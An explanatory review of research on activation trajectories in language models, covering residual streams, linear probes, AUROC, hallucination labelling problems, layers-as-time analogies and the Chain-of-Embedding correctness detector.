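# Does the path of activations through a language model's layers reveal how it reasons?

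## What is an activation trajectory, and what would count as a usable signal?

An activation trajectory is the ordered series of vectors that a language model computes for one token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's first layer to its last. Some researchers analyze this series as a signal, looking for signs that an answer is right or that a text is supported by its source. They need access to a model's internals to do this, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers (called weights or parameters). The experiments rarely include models with more than about 70 billion parameters or the most capable commercial systems.

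### From text to the next token

Most current language models are trained on a single task, predicting the token most likely to follow a given sequence (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the program appends it to the text. The computation then runs again for the next token, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

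Within a round, a lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model used throughout this research, the list has 4,096 entries. This first vector, the embedding, depends only on the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer changes it in two steps. An attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so "bank" after "river" can end up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary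 entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Subtracting the vector before a layer from the vector after it therefore gives exactly what that layer contributed.

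### The grid of hidden states

Write h(t, l) for the vector of token t after layer l, with l = 0 for the embedding. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The update from one layer to the next is

h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + f(h)

where f stands for the combined work of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The short form hides something. Through attention, f depends on the hidden states of all earlier tokens as well as on h(t, l), so two tokens with identical vectors at layer 10 can part ways at layer 11 if they stand in different texts. That is awkward for anyone who wants to read the layers as moments in time.

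The displacement is the difference between successive states, d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l). If each state had only two numbers, a token might go from (1, 0) to (1, 2) to (4, 6). Its displacements would be (0, 2) and (3, 4), with lengths 2 and 5, so the second layer would have moved it further and in a new direction. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) use only displacements. They reason that much of a hidden state is content that persists across layers, such as which word the token is, and that subtraction cancels this content and leaves what the layer added.

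The hidden states of a text form a grid, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures changes along both axes. Along the layer axis, it takes the length of h(t, l) − h(t, l−1), the change in a token's hidden state from one layer to the next. Along the token axis, it takes the length of h(t, l) − h(t−1, l), the change between neighbouring tokens at the same layer. A large value on the token axis may only mean that the next word is a different word. At the embedding layer, it can only mean this, so the paper excludes that layer from its token-axis measure.

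The grid is big. For Llama-3.1-8B an answer of 100 tokens yields 3,300 hidden states, counting the embeddings, or about 13.5 million numbers. Everyone condenses it somehow, and the choices differ a good deal:

- *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines the trajectory for a single token, from its embedding to the final state that predicts the next token.
- Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, average the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, at four layers in the upper part of the model.
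- Damirchi and colleagues keep every token and every layer and lay the displacements end to end, one token after another, in a single long sequence.

Two papers on trajectories may therefore have given their detectors quite different inputs, so a result for one kind of input may not hold for another.

### Probes, test sets and the AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as correct or incorrect, from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the language model.

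Researchers fit the probe on one set of labelled examples, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. This separation is essential with vectors this long, because a probe with many adjustable weights can fit its training labels without fitting a real pattern. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, uses 400 items per dataset and splits them 70:10:20 into training, validation and test sets. The probe has up to 4,096 weights and only 280 training items. In general, a linear probe with that many weights could fit 280 labels perfectly even if they were assigned at random, so only its performance on the 80 test items shows whether it fits a real pattern. Those items come from the same dataset as the training items, so they don't test transfer, which is performance on a dataset or task that played no part in training.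 Aiersilan leaves transfer to future work.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector of ungrounded text, meaning text that its source doesn't support, gives two ungrounded texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two grounded texts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each ungrounded text with each grounded one makes four pairs. The ungrounded text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

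The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75. Anyone acting on the scores also needs a cut-off, which the AUROC does not supply. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector catches one ungrounded text, misses the other and raises one false alarm. The AUROC is also noisy on small test sets. With 40 positive and 40 negative texts, a single badly scored text can put up to 40 of the 1,600 pairs in the wrong order and shift the AUROC by 0.025. Some of the differences between rival detectors are no larger than that.

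### Correct, grounded, soundly reasoned

A detector can only be as clear as its labels, and papers in this field often use one name for three different properties. An answer is correct if it is true of the world. It is grounded if the source text given to the model supports it. It is soundly reasoned if the written steps lead to the conclusion. Suppose the source reads: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. The Sydney Opera House opened 41 years later." If the question is when the Opera House opened, the correct answer is 1973.

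| The model's answer | Correct | Grounded | Soundly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 plus 41 is 1973. | yes | yes | yes |
| 1932 plus 41 is 1973. Jørn Utzon designed the building. | yes | no | yes |
| 1932 plus 31 is 1963. (The source has a misprint, "31 years later".) | no | yes | yes |
| The bridge opened before the Opera House, so the answer is 1973. | yes | yes | no |

The word "hallucination" is used for the failures in both the second and third rows. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) use it for ungrounded text, whether or not the text is true, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* In their example, a story mentions a Nubian goat and a summary adds that the Nubian is a British breed. The addition is correct, but it still counts as a hallucination. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) targets factual correctness and warns against equating factual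 errors with unsupported text or reasoning errors.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this confusion and defines the two criteria formally. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is false. The criteria disagree about correct answers that add a true detail missing from the reference, which chat models commonly give. The researchers had a person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked as hallucinated 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human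 annotator had accepted. A prompt that asked about factual correctness cut these false alarms to 40. Claude Opus 4.7 made only 28 under the first prompt, so the number of false alarms depends on the judge model as well as the prompt.

Many detector papers use even cruder labels. Valjakka and colleagues list several that count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a short reference answer passes a threshold, which is 0.3 in one paper and 0.5 in others. A probe trained on such labels may be learning to detect answer length rather than correctness.

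A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, had people check 2,044 steps in 437 written chains of reasoning over source texts. Of the chains with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The test set consists of cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so this figure does not estimate everyday behaviour. A "faulty" step may also be either a bad inference or an unsupported claim. But *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) supports the same conclusion with 10,734 chains from three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers followed reasoning that fell below the study's quality threshold.

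Recall is one way this can happen. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines mathematical solutions that jump to the right answer from written steps that don't lead to it. When the models had to answer the same problems without writing any steps, the right answer was among the top candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where the solution had a right answer but other kinds of flaws in its reasoning. Memorised answers are a plausible reason, though a narrow range of possible answers also helps.

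So a probe can separate correct from incorrect answers well without detecting reasoning, because many of the correct answers may be lucky guesses or remembered results. The model's written steps can also be valid but misdescribe how it got its answer. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that "faithfulness" can mean either that a step agrees with the question and the previous steps, or that it accurately represents the model's internal process.

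### Supplied answers and live generation

Who wrote the text also matters. In many experiments, the benchmark supplies the answer and the model only reads it. For a synthetic dataset, for instance, Aiersilan completes "The capital of France is" once with "Paris" and once with "Berlin", then runs each version through the model and records the hidden states. Damirchi and colleagues also attach ready-made candidate answers to a prompt. In live generation, the model being studied writes its own answer, and someone labels it afterwards.

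"Teacher forcing" properly means running a model on a fixed text instead of letting it choose each next token. The literature often uses the term for supplied answers, but the fixed text can also be one the model wrote itself. As CH-Wang and colleagues point out, a single pass over a finished text can recover the states the model had while writing it, because each token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, each model first answers the questions and then processes its own answers while the researchers extract the hidden states. The study therefore counts as live generation, even though the extraction uses teacher forcing.

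An intermediate case is the observer model, which reads text that another model wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use "live generation" only for datasets whose responses a model wrote freely, with labels added later. Those responses came with the datasets, so the twelve models they examined appear to have read other models' text. An observer model's hidden states may carry information about the text, but they cannot show how the text was produced.

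Results can differ greatly between the two settings. On supplied answers, Aiersilan's linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while methods that draw several fresh answers from the model and measure how much they disagree never passed 0.541. Aiersilan explains that the comparison is uneven because the fresh answers don't depend on the supplied one. The probes' task was also easier than detecting a model's errors as it writes. A supplied falsehood may be something the model would never write, and the model's hidden states may only reflect that a word was unlikely. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong words a reasonable probability. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on errors introduced by editing did poorly on errors a model made itself.

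### What "usable" means

A basic objection to studying the trajectory is that, strictly speaking, it adds no information to the text. Anyone who has the text and the weights can run the model and recompute the trajectory, to within rounding error. For a given model, the trajectory is therefore a fixed function of the text, and the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a function of the text cannot hold more information about something else than the text does.

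The strict sense assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the trouble with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, yet to an ordinary reader it is worthless. Decryption creates no information and makes a great deal of it usable. To measure this, Xu and colleagues fix a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes, and define

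I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting the label Y from the data X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see X.

Suppose half of a set of texts are grounded. Without seeing the texts, the best prediction is 50% every time, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per text. If a linear probe on the trajectory gives the true label a probability of 80% each time, its loss is 0.32 bits, so the trajectory holds 0.68 bits of usable information for linear probes. If the best linear probe on the words alone gives the true label 60%, its loss is 0.74 bits, so the words hold 0.26 bits. The model's computation has made more of the information usable by linear probes, although the text already contained all of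 it.

The same argument applies to a single layer. The hidden states of all tokens at layer 10 determine everything in the layers above, so those later layers can only make the information easier to extract. The argument doesn't apply to a summary of output probabilities, such as the average probability of the written tokens. That summary discards most of the final vector, so the trajectory may contain information that the summary lacks.

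Subtracting a baseline's score from the score for hidden states can mislead when the two provide evidence about different cases. For a better comparison, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden states, then measure how much the second improves on the first. In RoBERTa, an older language model, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. The new comparison showed that only the information already present in the embeddings faded.

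A trajectory signal is usable if a simple probe predicts the label on unseen texts better from the trajectory than from the text, the output probabilities or one well-chosen layer. Beating a probe on word counts may show only that language models store facts. A word-count probe cannot learn that Berlin is not the capital of France unless its training examples happen to include that fact, whereas hidden states come from a model trained on a vast amount of writing. A second language model reading the same text is a much harder baseline to beat. The trajectory probe also has to stay simple, since a powerful one could compute the label itself. A signal that passes all these comparisons is usable by the probe, but the language model may not use it to produce its answer.

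## Can the layers be read as moments in time?

In physics, a trajectory is the path of a moving body. A model's layers can be compared to moments on such a path because the formula by which a layer updates the residual stream has the same form as a standard method for computing paths, although a hidden state does not follow a path through time as a moving body does.

Suppose a differential equation gives the velocity of a point for every position x and time s, written dx/ds = φ(x, s). Euler's method approximates the path with short straight steps. It works out the velocity at the current position, moves the point at that velocity for a short time Δs, and starts again from the new position:

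x(s + Δs) = x(s) + Δs · φ(x(s), s)

The residual update h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + f(h) can be read as a step in time if the layer number is treated as time and the layer's output, f(h), as velocity multiplied by the time step. Fein-Ashley (2025) proves in *Flowing Through Layers* that hidden states converge to the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes Lipschitz continuity, which puts a fixed limit on how much a function can stretch the distance between inputs. However, the result describes the limit of infinitely many layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

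### Evidence of continuous movement

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used methods from neuroscience for tracking the activity of populations of neurons over time. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the last token's vector before the attention block and before the feed-forward block in each layer, which gave 64 snapshots per passage. For each entry in the vector, they correlated its values in one snapshot with those in the next, across all the passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

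This continuity is strong, but the architecture makes it likely. Each block adds to the vector, so differences between passages in any one number persist into the next snapshot unless the added amount also varies a lot between passages.

They also plotted each number against its own rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order. The researchers compare the curves to unstable periodic orbits, but there may be a simpler explanation. Any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in such a plot, because its value rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while that rate is negative.

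The most interesting experiment tested for an attractor, a region that a system moves towards from many starting points. Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the hidden states to the two directions in which they varied most and laid a grid of points over that plane, typically ten by ten. They then "teleported" the model's state to each point by replacing the vector at a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states moved back towards their normal path. After replacements at layer 0, they often ended up far from it. At layer 31 the effect was even more drastic, though the states had almost no layers left in which to recover. The paper's discussion places the self-correction in the lower layers, which doesn't match these results well.

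The test used a single prompt, and a vector rebuilt from two directions lacks most of what a normal hidden state contains. The researchers suggest gentler perturbations as a next step. The measurements support the idea of an orderly path, but they don't link it to correctness because none of them involved right or wrong answers.

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found regularity in the paths that prompts take through the layers. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, they fitted these paths with an equation that rotates and stretches the activation vector and adds random noise.

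### A new rule at every layer

A language model has different weights in every layer, so the rule that updates its activations changes at every step, whereas a planet obeys the same law of motion at every moment. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes the system as "non-autonomous" along the depth axis, meaning that its rule depends on time, while along the token axis the model applies the same function repeatedly. The token axis is therefore the more natural candidate for time, and most of the paper's analysis uses it.

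The rule can change from layer to layer and still fit a differential equation, as long as it changes smoothly. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) show what can go wrong otherwise in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* In one of their examples, a network has N layers, each with a single weight that is alternately 1 and −1. Each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by N, to its input. Every layer therefore adds 1/N, and the output is 1 higher than the network's input. A differential equation that moves the weight steadily from 1 to −1 and back must take it through zero. The average square is then only 1/3, so the total rise is also 1/3, however many layers the network has.

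Real language models seem close enough to this case to be a problem for the theory. *ODE Transformer* (2022), which builds a translation model on the Euler idea, warns that language systems learn quite different parameters in different layers, especially near the input. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fitted an equation of motion to averaged paths through two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each word in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the hidden states at all positions just before that word. The equation needed separate coefficients for every layer. In the smaller model, even a crude description that ignored the current state fitted far better when each layer had its own distribution of steps than when all layers shared one.

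The fitted equation predicted single steps fairly well. It was less accurate when it started at the first layer and ran on its own predictions. Halfway through the network, the simulated tokens were only about half as spread out as the real ones.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how the rule changes from layer to layer in three larger models. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input alters its output. One of their scores is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which stretches or shrinks along fixed perpendicular axes, and about 0.016 for a pure rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers mostly rotate small changes, while late layers preserve much of the vector's direction. The directions that a layer amplifies most in its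 output overlapped no more than chance would predict with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive.

An earlier paper, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), reports that training aligns the Jacobians of neighbouring layers. The two findings need not conflict, because two layers can respond to the same input directions and write to the same output directions even if the first layer's outputs are not the inputs the second responds to most strongly.

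### Growing vectors and turning directions

Hidden states also grow longer with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, attribute this to repeated addition and observe rapid growth in Llama-3.1-70B. Each block normalizes its input, so it responds to the vector's direction rather than its length. A displacement of length 5 can turn a vector of length 10 by up to 30 degrees, while a displacement of length 10 turns a vector of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. A detector that measures raw distance would count the second movement as bigger.

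In the 2025 study, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the residual stream speeds up in the later layers, while Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half change it less, except for the last few. These findings seem to contradict each other because the first uses absolute distance and the second uses distance relative to the vector's length. The models also differ in size.

A subtler problem with subtraction is that, although the displacement is exactly what the layer added, its meaning is less certain. If a model stores "this statement is true" in the first of two numbers at layer 10 and in the second at layer 11, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). That is a large displacement, but the information is the same. Directions turn in real models too. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that the true-false direction under an instruction to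 lie starts parallel to the honest one and becomes nearly opposite to it.

Much of each step from one layer to the next may also be the same for every token. In Quemy's averaged paths, a shift common to all tokens made up a median of 76% of a step's squared length. The share is probably lower for individual hidden states, because averaging removes differences between contexts. Still, a detector that measures only the length of each step may mostly be measuring which layer the step comes from.

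### A frame that moves with the layers

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, try to solve the coordinate problem by changing the axes along the way. Their method first subtracts any fixed offset that the normalization adds at a given layer. It then divides the layers into windows and builds a small set of axes, or frame, for each window as follows:

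1. At each layer in the window, multiply the hidden state by the model's output matrix, as if it were the last layer, and find the top-scoring token and its closest competitors.
2. Subtract each competitor's row of the output matrix from the top token's row. Movement along the resulting direction widens or narrows the top token's lead.
3. Collect these directions and keep the few that account for most of their variation.

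The hidden state's coordinates in this frame show how strongly the state favours some candidate words over others, and leave out most of its other content. But frames from neighbouring windows can't be compared directly. Suppose a state has coordinates (3, 0) in one window, and the next window's axes are rotated by a quarter turn, so the same state has coordinates (0, 3). Plain subtraction would give a step of about 4.2, although the state hasn't moved. The method finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up the two frames and applies it to the old coordinates before subtracting, which makes the step in this example zero. It then computes step lengths and turning angles from the aligned coordinates, and separately records how far the frame itself has drifted. It also subtracts the typical step of all the text's tokens at that layer, to correct for shifts the tokens share.

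Jeong and colleagues prove that the main measurements don't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes within a window, which is an improvement over raw subtraction. However, the frame only follows directions that separate likely next words according to the final output matrix. If the direction for "supported by the source" turns outside the frame, the method will miss it.

A small recurrent network trained on these measurements detected ungrounded answers with AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.765, depending on the task and the model. Determining how much the moving frame contributed would require comparing these scores with those of the same detector with fixed axes.

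### The seam between tokens

The frame connects the layers of one token, but a detector for whole answers also has to connect tokens. Damirchi and colleagues do this by placing one token's displacements after another's. In a model with 32 layers, entry 32 of their sequence is what the last layer added to the first token, and entry 33 is what the first layer added to the second token. These entries are adjacent, but no layer turns the first token's final vector into the second token's starting vector, because each token's residual stream starts from its own embedding.

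During live generation, a token's final state influences the next token only through the choice of a word. When the answer is supplied, the final state doesn't influence the next token at all. The model can also process all the tokens of a supplied text in parallel, layer by layer, so the long sequence doesn't follow the order of computation.

Information passes between tokens through attention, which connects each token to earlier ones at the same layer. In the long sequence, entries for the same layer of neighbouring tokens are 32 places apart, while the last layer of one token is right next to the first layer of the following token. A trained sequence model could learn to allow for these jumps, since they come at regular intervals. But a measure of smoothness or frequency computed over the whole sequence will pick up a 32-step cycle that comes from how the researchers arranged the data.

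### Running the layers out of order

If the layers were successive moments of a process, scrambling them should ruin the result. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this on older models, mainly Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, without retraining them. In separate tests, they skipped middle layers, reversed their order, shuffled them, or ran them in parallel and averaged the outputs. Performance mostly declined gradually as more layers were affected. Random order did less damage than reversal, and both did less than skipping. The first and last few layers were much more sensitive to such changes.

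Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. So the middle layers do different work, but each can still use a vector from a layer that doesn't normally come just before it. This suggests that they share a coordinate system to a fair extent, and that the problem of directions rotating between layers is worst near the first and last layers.

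Some tolerance is compatible with Euler's method. If layer A adds f and layer B adds g, the two orders give

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) and h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

The results differ only because each layer's output depends on what the other has added. When the additions are small, swapping two neighbours matters little. Reversing a long run of layers is a harder test because small differences can build up. If performance declines only gradually, that suggests much of the layers' work is closer to a sum than to a sequence. Reasoning tasks were an important exception, with scores on mathematical word problems and science questions falling most steeply. Scores on the word problems collapsed when the layers ran side by side.

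Later work supports treating the layers as a sum. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that most middle layers in Pythia models turn the hidden state by similar small angles, which get smaller in deeper models. Euler's method would produce the same pattern. But successive displacements had little direction in common, whereas short successive steps along a smooth path should point in roughly the same direction. Liu and colleagues propose that many layers make similar corrections with different errors, and that the errors partly cancel.

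Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network followed a smooth path, the depth-related part of the imitators' loss eventually fell in inverse proportion to roughly the cube of the number of layers. When the path was rough, it fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers itself. Their fit to language models gives an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to the rough case (1) than to the smooth one (3). However, the small networks had no attention, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They also do not rule out groups of layers with different functions.

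Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether successive layers carry out successive steps of reasoning. If a model solved a problem by passing intermediate results to later layers, harder problems should use later layers. They found that models did not use later layers for harder math problems or for questions that chain more facts together. In the arithmetic example they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, later steps of the calculation did not occur in later layers. An orderly path through the layers may therefore have no stages that match steps of reasoning.

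### What order has to add

Comparing layers to moments in time can still help a detector even if it describes the model poorly. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) starts from the Euler comparison but concludes that movement alone "under-determines the computation", and its detector also receives the hidden states at selected layers.

For a linear probe, displacements contain nothing that the states themselves lack. If w is a list of weights, then

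w · (h(t, l+1) − h(t, l)) = w · h(t, l+1) − w · h(t, l)

A probe that receives both states can compute the right-hand side without also being given their difference. Displacements might still help it learn from fewer examples or transfer better. However, a linear probe cannot compute lengths or turning angles from the states.

A fair test therefore compares a trajectory detector with an equally flexible detector that receives the same layers as an unordered set. To show that order matters, the trajectory detector has to predict correctness or grounding better, preferably on new tasks. If a sequence model does just as well after training on scrambled layers, its success comes from having access to several layers rather than from the movement between them.

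## Do simple measures of movement separate right answers from wrong ones?

The simplest trajectory detectors reduce a path through the layers to one or two numbers, such as its length, and compare those numbers between right and wrong answers. Many need no training. If wrong answers always differed from right ones in the same way, such a detector could work on a new task without labelled examples.

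### Speed, turning and distance

Damirchi and colleagues define several of these measures and name them after quantities in mechanics. Write d(l) for a token's displacement at layer l.

- Velocity is the length of the displacement, v(l) = ‖d(l)‖. Physicists would call this speed, since it has no direction.
- Acceleration is the change in velocity from one layer to the next, v(l) − v(l−1). A token whose displacements have lengths 2 and 5 has an acceleration of 3.
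- Directional agreement is the cosine of the angle between two successive displacements, d(l) · d(l−1) / (‖d(l)‖ ‖d(l−1)‖). It is 1 if the path goes straight on, 0 if it turns a right angle and −1 if it doubles back.
- Arc length is the sum of all the velocities, and so the total distance travelled.

Two paths start at (2, 0) and end at (2, 2). One goes straight through (2, 1), and the other detours through (3, 1).

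| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| States | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) |
| Displacements | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) |
| Velocities | 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Directional agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Arc length | 2 | 2.83 |
| Arc length ÷ direct distance | 1 | 1.41 |

Both of these paths end at (2, 2), so a detector that reads only the last layer cannot distinguish them, but their arc lengths differ. Acceleration doesn't distinguish them either, because it measures changes in speed and not in direction. A probe on the middle layer could also distinguish (2, 1) from (3, 1), so the example doesn't prove that movement is essential.

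The last row of the table gives the distance travelled divided by the chord, the straight-line distance between the path's two ends. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses this length-to-chord ratio to measure how indirect a word's path through the layers is.

The names of these measures can be misleading, so readers need to compare the formulas to tell whether two papers measured the same thing. Damirchi and colleagues call directional agreement "directional curvature" and write that higher values mean more abrupt turns, although their formula is highest for a perfectly straight path. Another paper calls the same cosine "directional acceleration".

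### Chain-of-Embedding

The best-known detector of this kind comes from *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which starts from an analogy with human thought. People who answer quickly and intuitively make more mistakes than people who deliberate, so a model's wrong answers might take a more direct path through its layers. The analogy is loose because every token passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is, so a longer path doesn't mean more computation.

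The method, Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), works on an answer that the model has just written:

1. At each layer, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. This leaves one vector per layer, h(0) to h(L).
2. For each pair of neighbouring layers, compute the distance M between the two averaged vectors and the angle A between them, as seen from the origin.
3. Divide each distance by the direct distance between h(0) and h(L), and each angle by the angle between h(0) and h(L). Otherwise an answer whose ends lie far apart would get a large score for that reason alone.
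4. Subtract the scaled angle from the scaled distance at each step, and average the results over the layers.

The combined score, CoE-R, is

CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ [ M(l) / M(ends) − A(l) / A(ends) ]

A higher score is supposed to mean the answer is more likely to be right. The distance part is the length-to-chord ratio divided by the number of layers.

The angle score is harder to interpret. As seen from the origin, the state's direction rotates by 26.6 degrees and then 18.4 on the straight path above, and by 18.4 degrees and then 26.6 on the bent path. Both pairs add up to 45 degrees, which is also the angle between the ends, so both paths get an angle score of 0.5. The bent path's right-angled turn doesn't affect this score. The distance scores are 0.5 and 0.71, so CoE-R is 0 for the straight path and 0.21 for the bent one.

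Wang and colleagues propose a second combination, CoE-C, because a single extreme value can dominate the sum in CoE-R. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow in the plane, with length M and heading A, and takes the length of the average arrow. If all the arrows have the same heading, CoE-C equals the average step length, however large the angles are. The angles therefore affect CoE-C only if they vary from layer to layer. For the two example paths, CoE-C is 1.00 and 1.41, almost exactly the average step lengths.

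The same thing seems to happen in real models. Wang and colleagues tested the components separately on four models, and on three of them CoE-C scored within 0.024 of distance alone in every subject area. They also prove that a single long step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R. But the proof scales both scores the same way, while the published formulas scale only CoE-R.

### What Chain-of-Embedding achieved

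Wang and colleagues had seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters generate answers to questions from six datasets, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly. In mathematics, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75, against 0.66 for the best alternative, the entropy of the output probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). In reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, CoE-C scored 0.64 to 0.65, and the best alternatives scored 0.55 to 0.59.

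These are real improvements over weak competitors, but they fit poorly with the paper's description of the underlying measurements. Wang and colleagues write that the distances and angles for Qwen2-7B's right and wrong answers form distributions that do not overlap, which should allow almost perfect detection. The better of the two CoE scores for that model was between 0.63 and 0.77, depending on the subject, so the distributions must overlap a good deal.

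The best argument for CoE-C is a comparison with trained probes on Llama-3-8B. ITI, a probe trained on TruthfulQA (a benchmark of common misconceptions), scored 0.83 on that benchmark, compared with 0.75 for CoE-C. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, ITI fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while CoE-C scored 0.71. CoE-C has no trained weights, so it cannot overfit to a training set. It also takes only about a millisecond per answer once the hidden states are available.

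But Wang and colleagues did use labels to design the formula. In labelled answers from Qwen2-7B, they found that right answers had larger distances and smaller angles than wrong ones, and they built both patterns into the formula. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, an earlier model from the same family, CoE-R scored only 0.38, which means it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Distance alone scored 0.75 there, so the angle term must have lowered the combined score.

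Another problem is that averaging over tokens can cancel out their individual movements. If one token moves by (0, 1) and another by (0, −1), their average doesn't move. More of this movement cancels out in a long answer than in a short one, so the score may partly reflect the answer's length.

### How later papers rate it

Later researchers have treated CoE as a serious competitor. *D²HScore* (2025), which proposes another training-free detector, names CoE as the most relevant earlier work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls both CoE scores strong baselines, even though it applies them to single reasoning steps in Llama-3.1-8B, a use Wang and colleagues did not design them for.

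Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Tracing the Traces*. They tested distance and angle separately on three models of about 14 billion parameters that write long chains of reasoning before answering. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and route-planning puzzles. Each model answered every problem five times. They averaged hidden states over blocks of 500 tokens, computed the CoE measures for each block, and then averaged those measures across blocks.

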